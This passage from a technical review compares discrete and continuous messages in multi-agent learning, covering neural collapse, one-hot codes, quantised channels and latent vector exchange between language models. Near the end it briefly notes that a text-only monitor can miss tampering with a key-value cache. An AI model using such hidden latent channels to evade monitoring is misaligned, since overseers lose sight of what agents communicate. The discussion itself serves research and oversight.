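Training may not find an optimal code. The best evidence that gradient training can find a simplex comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven standard image datasets, and continued long after the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly. They recorded the activations in the last layer before the final linear classifier. Activations for images of the same class became nearly identical. The class averages, once centred, became equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two approached −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which is about 96° for ten classes. The averages therefore approached the corners of a regular simplex, and the researchers named the whole process neural collapse.

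Papyan and colleagues explain the shape by treating the class averages as messages sent through Gaussian noise to a linear decoder. If no message can be longer than 1 and the noise is very weak, a simplex "or a rotation of it" gives the lowest error. This explains why an ideal designer would choose the shape but not how training reaches it, which they leave to later research.

We can only infer whether messages between agents collapse in the same way. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (2025) applies the idea to the actions of agents trained by policy gradients, not to their messages. The inference is strongest for a receiver with one linear layer and a softmax, trained on the correct answers, because the message is then the same kind of activation that collapsed in the classifiers. In the game with four rooms, we would expect such agents to drop the coordinates within each room from their messages,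 even though the reward doesn't penalise including them. The loss they train on keeps falling after every answer is right, as long as the receiver's confidence can still grow. The prediction is weaker for a deeper receiver, which could separate badly spaced messages in its own layers.

A perfect simplex also requires that the number of classes be no more than the number of dimensions plus one (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024). *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a study of networks that learn modular arithmetic, ties the simplex to tasks where balanced classification is the dominant goal, and in its account the task's own geometry can shape the representations instead. Equal distances between all messages are unlikely to suit a receiver that has to name a colour or a position.

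In a radio engineering experiment, O'Shea and Hoydis (2017), in *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, trained a sender network and a receiver network together, with gradients passing through a channel that added Gaussian noise. The sender saw only which of M messages to transmit, so it could produce at most M signals, and the informative result is where it placed them. With four messages and two real numbers per signal, the signals formed a square. With sixteen messages, they formed an evenly spaced ring or, when only the average power was limited, a grid with one signal at the origin. These results support even spacing, but they don't test the simplex itself, because a simplex of four or sixteen points needs more than two dimensions.

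### From equal spacing to single axes

The square that O'Shea and Hoydis found had "some arbitrary rotation". This is expected, because rotating all the messages together makes no difference in such noise, and the receiver's first layer can undo the rotation. For the same reason, the theorems on simplex codes do not determine how the simplex is oriented relative to the axes. A simplex becomes a set of one-hot vectors only if something else makes the axes special.

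That something is an operation that acts on each number separately. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, isolated its effect in autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. He changed only the activation function. The usual tanh squashes each coordinate on its own. His alternative squashes the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction alone:

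f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

The two activation functions give the same output for vectors along the axes and different outputs elsewhere. For example, the usual function maps (1, 1) to (0.76, 0.76), while the alternative maps it to (0.63, 0.63). With the usual function, the internal representations tended to form narrow clusters arranged around the axes, even though the data were close to continuous. With the alternative, they mostly stayed spread out. A second family of activation functions gave the same pattern.

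Bird's autoencoders involved no agents or reward, but an ordinary activation function may also have contributed to the clusters in any experiment that reports them as spontaneous. He also has preliminary evidence that the clustered networks reconstructed their input less accurately.

The designer's choice of axis-by-axis operation affects where the messages end up. A logistic function applied to each number favours the corners of a cube, which is why DIAL's codes are binary. Two softmax outputs can be √2 apart, the maximum distance, only if both are one-hot, so noise added after the softmax pushes a sender towards one-hot messages. Kågebäck and colleagues say this happened with their colour agents. In such a case, though, the axes come from the designers' choice of softmax.

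### A reward for common words

None of this breaks ties between synonyms. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) breaks them with an explicit reward. Its agents move around a plane with coloured landmarks. Each has a private goal, such as getting a particular agent to a particular landmark, and can utter one of 20 symbols at every time step. Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1 makes the messages discrete, and gradients pass through the messages and a differentiable simulation of the world.

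The extra reward treats each utterance as a draw from a process in which popular words become more popular. If the agents have produced n utterances, n(k) of them with symbol k, the probability of that symbol is

p(k) = n(k) / (α + n − 1)

where α sets the chance of a new word. The agents earn log p(k) for every utterance of k. Take α = 1 and 100 utterances: 60 of A, 30 of B and 10 of C. An utterance of A then earns −0.51 and one of C earns −2.30. If B and C mean the same thing, replacing every C with B raises the average from −0.90 to −0.67. With α = 1 this average is simply the message entropy with a minus sign, in natural units, and in the example the entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.97 bits.

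Mordatch and Abbeel report that agents used many symbols early in training and then settled on about as many as the task required, mostly with one symbol per meaning. Starting with a smaller vocabulary worked badly because training got stuck with several concepts sharing a symbol. The reward can explain why there are few symbols and few synonyms, but not why the symbols are one-hot, because they were one-hot from the first training step.

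In their experiments, the average reward was −0.332 in training, when messages were smooth vectors, and −0.392 afterwards, when agents sent sampled symbols. Without communication, it was −0.92 in both cases. Agents therefore lost about a tenth of the benefit of communicating when they switched to symbols, probably because they had used the fractions in the smooth vectors to over-encode, as in DIAL.

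### The case against one-hot symbols

If all symbols are equally far apart, noise is equally likely to turn a symbol into any other, however serious the mistake. A receiver also can't tell from the symbols themselves that two of them have similar meanings. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* and propose discrete tokens that are learned points in a continuous space.

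They begin with a game in which a speaker sends one of several tokens, each a list of numbers between 0 and 1, over a channel that adds Gaussian noise, and a listener guesses which token was sent. They argue that one-hot tokens are optimal if the number of tokens equals the length of each list, all tokens are equally common and all errors are equally bad. Then they drop these assumptions. If confusing tokens 1 and 2 carries no penalty, it is better to represent both as (1, 1, 0) and the third as (0, 0, 1). With noise of 0.5, this raises the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96. If tokens 1 and 2 each occur 49.9% of the time, it is better to put them at (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) and the rare third token halfway between them, which raises the reward from 0.92 to 0.96.

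These counterexamples hold, but the positive half of the argument concedes too much to one-hot vectors. The derivation replaces the chance of confusion with the sum of squared distances between tokens, a measure that can't tell the simplex from the three-bit cube. The proof also shows only that no small change to the one-hot tokens increases this sum. With eight tokens of eight numbers each, a large change does:

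00000000, 01010101, 00110011, 01100110, 00001111, 01011010, 00111100, 01101001

Any two of these codewords differ in four places, so they are 2 apart, compared with 1.41 for one-hot vectors. With noise of 0.5, a listener choosing between two tokens would be wrong 2.3% of the time instead of 7.9%. This code is also a regular simplex, but it is larger and its points don't lie on single axes. One-hot vectors are nearly ideal when the message's Euclidean length is limited, but not when each number has its own limit.

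In the agents proposed by Tucker and colleagues, the sender first picks a one-hot vector with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, then multiplies it by a learned matrix whose rows are the tokens. The designers fix the number of discrete tokens, and the agents learn their positions in training. The later VQ-VIB reverses the order, starting from a point rather than a symbol. Tucker and colleagues trained the one-hot agents with MADDPG, a reinforcement learning method, to guide a listener to one of several landmarks. The figures are median rewards over five runs, and values closer to zero are better.

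| Landmarks | Numbers per token | Noise in training | Learned tokens | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, equally common | 9 | 0.9 | −124 | −201 |
| Three, one of them rare | 9 | 0.9 | −100 | −136 |
| Nine, in three groups | 3 | none | −60 | −96 |
| Nine, in three groups | 9 | none | −65 | −66 |
| Nine, in three groups | 9 | 0.5 | −100 | −132 |

They present this as robustness to noise, but their appendix says they trained the agents with noise and evaluated them without it, so the table shows how well agents learned in noise. Similarity between tokens is only one of several sources of the advantage. Three tokens in a nine-dimensional cube can be 2.45 apart, against 1.41 for one-hot vectors, so the advantage in the first row could come simply from larger signals. In the third row, a one-hot channel three numbers wide has only three symbols for nine landmarks. The last row is the best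 evidence for the objection, because tokens for neighbouring landmarks moved together and the three groups moved apart, so noise mostly caused small errors. In the same task without noise, the two kinds of token did equally well.

That tie makes sense, because over a clean channel a receiver can map one-hot symbols to learned vectors that reflect the symbols' similarity. This fails only when noise reaches the one-hot vector before the receiver reads it, or when the receiver gets a symbol it has never learned.

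### Unseen tokens and human partners

A one-hot receiver cannot interpret an unfamiliar symbol, but a point between two familiar tokens may mean something. In another navigation task, Tucker and colleagues replaced the sender's token with a mixture of two tokens, and the receiver often went to a place between the two it associated with those tokens. In the Extremity Game, by contrast, receivers had switched abruptly from one function to another.

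The researchers then tried tokens based on human words. A speaker saw a photograph of one of ten kinds of thing, six animals and four vehicles, and a listener had to pick it out from a pair. Confusing two animals or two vehicles still earned a reward of 0.75. The researchers left one animal and one vehicle out of training and repeated this for all 24 combinations, with five teams each. The tokens came from a language model's representations of the class names, reduced to three numbers, rather than emerging between the agents, which learned to use them from 100 labelled examples. One-hot agents had ten symbols and also got 100 labelled examples.

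| Test | Language-model tokens | One-hot | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, agents' own messages | 93% | 96% | 91% |
| Familiar kinds, people's descriptions | 70% | not possible | 73% |
| New kinds, agents' own messages | 66% | 69% | 68% |
| New kinds, class names | 58% | 50% | 55% |
| New kinds, people's descriptions | 56% | not possible | 53% |

Chance is 50%. One-hot symbols were slightly better when agents talked to each other, even about new kinds of thing. The tokens were better when the message came from outside, with a large advantage for descriptions of familiar kinds, which one-hot agents couldn't receive, and a small one for new kinds. Hand-made tokens that grouped animals and vehicles more tightly raised the score for new class names to 62%. But tokens within a group were easy to confuse, so agents using them identified only 80% of familiar photographs from their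 own messages.

In the last experiment, people took the listener's place. This time the positions of the tokens were learned, in two dimensions, though extra supervision taught the speaker to use a separate token for each kind. Participants saw a plot with eight labelled tokens and one unlabelled one, and chose which of two photographs the unlabelled token stood for. They were right 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a plot made from the language model's representations, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). An unlabelled one-hot symbol would not have helped them choose, since it is equally far from all the others. But one photograph always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so participants only had to see which group the token was nearer to, and the reward for near misses had encouraged that grouping.

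## Agents that do as well or better with continuous messages

Many teams of agents use neither learned tokens nor one-hot symbols, which are both discrete. An early example is CommNet, a 2016 system by Sukhbaatar and Fergus. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) say that CommNet agents communicate by averaging their hidden states, the vectors inside their networks. The messages stay continuous because no step rounds them or picks a symbol.

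A noiseless channel for real numbers can carry any code that a symbol channel of the same width can, so its best code is at least as good. If agents do better with symbols, the cause must be something else, such as noise, the training method, or who has to read the messages. In most direct comparisons, agents have done as well or better with continuous messages. These comparisons can show that agents don't need discrete messages, but they rarely measure how the messages are arranged, so they can't show that the messages stayed spread out instead of forming clusters.

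### Rounding without loss

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, trained a sender and a receiver on four games with three kinds of channel. In three of the games, the sender describes a target and the receiver picks it out of a set of candidates. One of these games uses artificial objects with four attributes of ten values each, another uses photographs, and the third uses questions that customers sent to a bank. In the fourth game, the sender sees a bank question and the receiver picks its category. The receiver learns from the correct answers and gradients pass back through the channel, so training uses no reinforcement learning.

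In the continuous channel, each word consists of 100 real numbers. In the Gumbel-Softmax channel, each word is a single symbol. The quantised channel starts from real numbers and makes them discrete in three steps.

1. It rescales the numbers in the message to the range from 0 to 1.
2. It divides each number by a step size, which is 1 divided by the number of symbols in the alphabet, and rounds the result to a whole number. This whole number is the symbol.
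3. It multiplies the symbol by the step size and passes the result to the receiver.

With an alphabet of ten, the step size is 0.1, so 0.37 becomes the symbol 4 and the receiver gets 0.4. Each number is rounded separately, without the learned codebook that the later quantised channel in *CTD* uses. A word of 100 such numbers can take 10¹⁰⁰ values, compared with only 100 for a one-hot vector of the same length.

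The table gives accuracy with the largest number of candidates, averaged over three runs. The continuous and quantised messages are one word long.

| Game (candidates) | Continuous | Quantised | Gumbel-Softmax, one word | Gumbel-Softmax, six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (10,000) | 99.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Photographs (100) | 96.2% | 96.2% | 13.2% | 3.3% |
| Bank questions (77) | 94.5% | 94.5% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
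| Question categories (77) | 92.0% | 92.5% | 25.8% | 46.0% |

Carmeli and colleagues found that the quantised messages did as well as the continuous ones, even though they were fully discrete. Discreteness therefore does not always hurt performance, although the same paper sums up earlier work with reinforcement learning and Gumbel-Softmax as "the more discrete the channel, the worse the system's performance". Something other than discreteness must have made Gumbel-Softmax perform worse.

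Accuracy was low in the one-word object game because 100 symbols can't tell 10,000 objects apart. Even an ideal pair would be right only about 1% of the time. In the category game, 100 symbols are more than enough for 77 categories, but the trained sender used only 20 of them on the test questions. If each symbol stands for one category and all categories are equally common, 20 symbols allow an accuracy of 26%, almost exactly what the agents achieved. They had apparently failed to learn to use the others. With six words, the channel in the object game had a million possible messages and the sender used 948 different ones for 1,000 test objects, but accuracy was still low and varied widely between runs. Carmeli and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training recurrent networks with discrete messages.

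They also point out that continuous messages allow an easy solution in the games where the receiver looks for the target itself. If both agents encode objects in the same way, the sender can transmit its encoding and the receiver can choose the candidate whose encoding is most similar, so they don't have to invent a code. This shortcut doesn't work in the category game, where the sender and receiver see different things. Continuous messages did just as well as quantised ones there too, so the shortcut can't be the only reason they succeed.

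The quantised results in the table come from agents that trained with continuous messages, which the researchers rounded only afterwards. These results do not show that the messages had already clustered, because 100 numbers with ten levels each leave plenty of room for rounding without confusing any two messages. Results with fewer levels hint that the messages had not clustered. In the object game with 50 numbers per word, agents that trained with rounding performed as well as possible even with two levels, while agents that trained without it needed more than four. If the latter agents' raw numbers had gathered at two extremes, as DIAL's did with noise, rounding to two levels should have done little harm. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not plot the raw messages.

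### Reinforcement learners with both kinds of message

Li and colleagues compared discrete and continuous messages in teams trained by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Every agent broadcasts a message to all the others. Depending on the version, the message is the raw vector from the agent's network, a one-hot vector that marks the largest entry, or a string of bits, each set by comparing two entries. The last two are discrete by design. In the abstract, they describe the performance of discrete and continuous messages as "comparable", but the results differ by task.

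In the first task, five agents drawn at random from a larger group each pull one of five levers, and the reward is the share of levers that at least one agent pulls. Choosing at random would earn 0.67. Continuous messages did best. Strings of 32 bits did best among the discrete formats, while one-hot messages got worse once the vocabulary exceeded 128 symbols. In the second task, four predators that can't see each other have to catch prey in pairs. Continuous messages and 32-bit strings tied for best. In the third task, three two-legged robots carry a package together. One-hot messages did about as well as continuous ones, but bit strings did worse, especially long ones. Continuous messages of only four numbers also did badly.

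These comparisons also change how the layer that produces the message learns. Making a message discrete by picking its largest entry blocks the gradient, so the layer can't learn from what the receivers do with the message. The design partly makes up for this by also feeding the layer's raw output into the sender's own choice of action. With continuous messages, the layer can learn from both the sender's action and the receivers' responses.

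Each receiver also combines the incoming messages into a sum with learned weights, so it doesn't see the separate symbols. If two agents send the bit strings 10 and 01 and the weights are equal, the sum is the same as for 11 and 00. A sum of one-hot vectors still shows which symbols the agents sent. This may be why one-hot messages did slightly better than bit strings with the same vocabulary in the predator task. It may also help explain why equal weights hurt teams with discrete messages much more than teams with continuous ones.

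In *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, Villanger and Bojesen (2023) avoided the difference in gradients by using REINFORCE to train agents to send real numbers, with no gradient passing between the agents. One agent knows a sequence of three letters from an alphabet of three. The other guesses the sequence, gets a message, and guesses again until it is right or runs out of turns. In the discrete version, the message consists of symbols, again from an alphabet of three. In the continuous version, the sender's network sets the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the message is drawn.

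Some agents also had an incentive to send varied messages. When messages were symbols, this incentive encouraged the sender to use the whole vocabulary while staying fairly predictable in any one situation. When they were real numbers, it penalised any two messages in a batch that were too close together. The table gives the best average return in each condition over 30 runs. A perfect team's expected return is 1.

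| Training of the messages | Continuous | Discrete |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.778 | 0.693 |
| Incentive for variety | 0.803 | 0.551 |
| Both | 0.897 | 0.782 |

Continuous messages did better even though the sender has to convey something discrete, one of only 27 possible sequences. When gradients could also pass between the agents, continuous messages reached 0.958. The penalty on close messages discourages clustering. With 2,048 games in a batch, many messages are about the same sequence, and the penalty pushes even these apart. The best results therefore came from agents whose training discouraged clusters. The first row is the fairest comparison of the two channels, because the incentive for variety takes a different form in each. Even there, the agents with symbols had somewhat different networks, so the gap may not be due to the channel alone.

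### Equal accuracy, but more collapses

A closely matched control in Kaszyński's experiment gives some support to the case for symbols. In his game, four senders each see part of a video in which one ball hits another. The receiver gets their messages about two collisions and has to say in which one the struck ball was heavier relative to the ball that hit it, and in which one the balls were more elastic. Each sender normally transmits two Gumbel-Softmax symbols from a vocabulary of five, so the messages about each collision total 40 numbers in one-hot form. The control replaces each symbol with five real numbers between −1 and 1, which keeps the total at 40. In both versions, gradients pass from the receiver to the senders.

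Kaszyński trained the discrete and continuous versions 20 times each and describes their accuracy on new combinations of properties as comparable. The discrete version was right 87.4% of the time in his main experiment, but he gives no figure for the continuous runs.

Selectivity, which measures whether separate parts of a message carry separate properties, was 0.807 for discrete messages and 0.722 for continuous ones. The test sets a block of ten numbers to zero and records how much accuracy the receiver loses on each comparison. If accuracy falls by 8 points for mass and 2 points for elasticity, the block mainly conveys mass, which accounts for 80% of the loss. Kaszyński calls selectivity a ratio of targeted to non-targeted disruption, but a ratio below 1 would mean that the non-targeted property was disrupted more, so the figures are probably shares, like the 80% in the example. Because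 a block of ten numbers is one sender's entire message, the measure can show that senders specialise, but not that each symbol within a message has its own meaning.

Five of the 20 continuous runs showed what Kaszyński calls representational collapse, and none of the discrete runs did. He doesn't define the term, but it usually means that a network gives nearly the same output for every input, so the receiver would learn almost nothing from the messages. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The continuous runs also matched the discrete ones on average, which is hard to explain if a quarter of them failed completely. Either the average excludes the collapsed runs or their messages still carried useful information.

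The training method may have favoured symbols. Kaszyński developed the settings for the discrete version and used them for both. The discrete runs also included a bonus that guards against the loss of symbols, and he mentions no equivalent for the continuous runs. The program replaced all the receivers every 40 passes through the data, so a code had to be easy for a new receiver to learn. The collapses may therefore show only that symbols are more stable under this kind of training. Kaszyński doesn't report whether the continuous messages clustered.

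### What language models lose by using words

Teams of large language models usually communicate in text, a discrete channel with a very large vocabulary. A growing number of systems let them exchange vectors instead. *Beyond tokens* surveys eighteen such works up to July 2026. It calls this latent communication and distinguishes three main things a sender can transmit.

- **Embeddings.** A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. These vectors are the input to its first layer.
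- **Hidden states.** Each layer turns the vectors it receives into new ones, which also reflect the surrounding text. The output of a layer for a given token is a hidden state.
- **Stored attention values.** Each layer also computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, which let later tokens find and use information about it. The model stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

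Embeddings take up the least space and depend least on the model's design. A key-value cache preserves the most detail, but it grows with the length of the text, and another model usually can't use it without translation.

To produce each token, a language model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every possible token and then samples one. Suppose a planning agent gives "substitute" a probability of 0.55 and "integrate" 0.40, and samples "substitute". The receiving agent gets the same token as it would if the probability had been 0.99, so it can't tell from that token that "integrate" was a close alternative. The planner could mention the alternative, but that would take a longer message.

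In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the information a message made of tokens can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most 17.2 bits, so 64 tokens carry at most about 1,100 bits, however much information the hidden states contained. *Beyond tokens* contrasts the 15 to 17 bits in a token with more than 40,000 in a single hidden state. The 40,000 bits are a measure of storage capacity, and the amount that is relevant to the task or that another network can read may be smaller. The receivers in the Extremity Game, for example, used almost none of the variation within a cluster.

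### Whether the receiver can read the vectors

A receiver can't take another model's hidden states directly as input, because the receiver's first layer is built to take embeddings. Peng and colleagues deal with this without training anything. The sender writes its message as usual. The program then takes the final-layer hidden states for the last 64 tokens and adjusts them in three steps.

1. It centres the hidden states, evens out their spread, and rotates them to match the embeddings of the same 64 tokens as closely as possible. The rotation preserves the distances between them.
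2. It gives each vector the average length of an embedding. In one of the models, hidden states are about 140 times as long as embeddings.
3. It moves each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

The receiver gets these 64 vectors in front of its prompt, where words would normally go. Peng and colleagues tested teams of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge) on mathematics, science, medicine and programming. All four agents in a team are copies of the same model. The table gives average scores, with LatentMAS, an earlier method that passes key-value caches, for comparison.

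| Model | One agent | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |

StateBridge had the best score in 20 of the 26 combinations of model and task and tied for best in two more. LatentMAS also sends continuous information, but with OLMo3 it did far worse than text and worse than a single agent. How the receiver reads the vectors evidently matters at least as much as how much information they contain. When Peng and colleagues replaced the rotation with a linear map that distorted distances, the average for Qwen3-4B fell from 82.4 to 74.9. With random vectors, it fell to 48.8.

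The third step makes the messages slightly more discrete by pulling them towards a finite set of points. Qwen3-4B averaged 80.2 without this step, and 79.6, 80.8, 82.4, 81.2 and 80.7 with pulls of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, so a stronger pull does not consistently help or harm. A pull of 100% would turn every vector into a token's embedding. Comparing that with 30% would show how much the continuous part of the message contributes, but the reported results stop at 60%.

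In StateBridge, the sender still reasons and writes in words. *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the words in which the sender reasons. At each step, the sender's next input is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of up to ten likely tokens, instead of a single sampled token. The weights favour likely tokens whose embeddings are similar to those of other likely tokens. The receiver gets up to 400 of these mixtures, rebuilt from the receiver's own token embeddings.

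For each mixture, the receiver also gets a list of 32 tokens, each with a number showing how strongly an intermediate layer of the sender points towards that token. The program uses these numbers to adjust an intermediate layer of the receiver. The messages are therefore continuous, but their coordinates are tokens, which both models know. The next table gives results, averaged over three runs, for a team in which Qwen3-8B sends and the smaller Qwen3-4B receives.

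| Test | Text | Mixtures only | Mixtures and lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.3% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 93.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 68.3% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 46.0% | 49.5% | 54.5% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 71.2% | 73.5% | 76.7% |
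| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 61.4% | 59.7% | 62.9% |

The full method beat text on all seven tests, but the mixtures alone did worse than text on three. The comparison also changes both how the sender thinks and how it communicates. The continuous sender could take up to 32,768 steps, while the text sender had to stop after 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, depending on the test. Extra steps don't fully explain the results, since a control with the same number of steps but LatentMAS's way of thinking scored lower on every test. The comparison lacks a sender that thinks in mixtures and then reports in words.

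### Channels that engineers built

The vectors in these systems are not emergent codes. Peng and colleagues calculate their rotation directly, and Wang and colleagues keep both models fixed. Most of the methods in *Beyond tokens* need no training either. The sender gets no feedback on whether a message helped, so a shared reward cannot make its messages cluster or keep them apart. The experiments test how much a continuous channel helps models that can already communicate in words.

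*Latent-DARM* (Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to learned communication. Its planner is a diffusion language model, which fills in the words of a plan in any order, and an ordinary language model uses the plan to answer the question. A small network translates the planner's hidden states into inputs for the second model. This network learns from the error in the final answer, which passes back through the second model as it does through the receiver in DIAL. However, the training is supervised, and the planner stays fixed.

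The trained link did much better than text on hard mathematics. On the most difficult level of one benchmark, accuracy rose from 27% to between 36% and 54%, depending on the length of the plan. The link did worse than text on two sets of school science questions and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 52.5% with text to 15.5% with the longest plan, well below chance. The translating network had trained on questions from the mathematics benchmark and the science sets, but not on MMLU. The text channel had no such training, so part of the gain in mathematics may come from this training rather than from continuous messages. Berrayana and colleagues write that they left both models unchanged, but their training details mention small trainable additions to the second one.

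Any clusters found in messages like these would be hard to interpret. Language models learn from text, so their embeddings and hidden states already reflect a division of the world into words. The clusters might copy something discrete in the input, as with the ten functions in the Extremity Game.

### Where symbols should still do better

Continuous messages should do at least as well as discrete ones when the channel has little noise and ample bandwidth, and the agents trained together or are copies of one model. Discrete messages may do better when the noise is large relative to the range of signals, although the best message for a Gaussian source under a limit on average power is still a scaled copy of the source. Discrete messages can also do better when training data is scarce or mislabelled. In experiments by Kharitonov and colleagues, they made it harder for agents to memorise the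 data.

Bandwidth matters too. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, 64 of them take up 4.2 million bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as 64 tokens. *Beyond tokens* gives a rule for when sending such vectors saves time:

time saved > setup time + S/B + alignment time + insertion time

Here S is the size of the message, B is the bandwidth, and the time saved is the time the models would have spent writing and reading text. The rule is easy to satisfy on a single machine, but may not be easy to satisfy over a slow network or with short prompts.

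A new partner is a harder test for continuous messages, because their meaning depends on the internal geometry of particular networks. Wang and colleagues sent messages from Qwen3-8B to a Llama model, which has a different vocabulary and comes from another developer. The Llama model got 40 of 198 GPQA-Diamond questions right without messages, 73 with text and 75 with J-Comm, so the continuous messages still conveyed useful information. Between the two Qwen models, J-Comm had beaten text by 17 questions. The Llama experiment used messages a tenth as long, so the change of partner may not account for the whole difference.

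Symbols should help most when one of the partners is a person. Li and colleagues let a person choose one predator's messages from a vocabulary of 16. The person had a map of past situations, each labelled with the message the trained agents had sent, and looked for those most like the current one. The predators did slightly worse than with the agent's own messages and better than with random ones, though the test with a person lasted only 20 games. Li and colleagues did not test continuous messages this way, which would not have given the person a short list to choose from. Continuous messages are also harder to check. *Beyond tokens* cites evidence that a monitor that reads only the agents' text can miss tampering with a key-value cache.

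J-Comm's lists of tokens are a partial exception, because a person can read them. For a medical question about a genetic abnormality, the strongest entries included "apoptosis" (programmed cell death) and "inhibition". These words describe the relevant mechanism, although neither appears in the question or its answer choices. But the receiver also answered correctly when it got the lists from a different medical question, or no lists at all, so the lists' readability does not show that the receiver relied on them.
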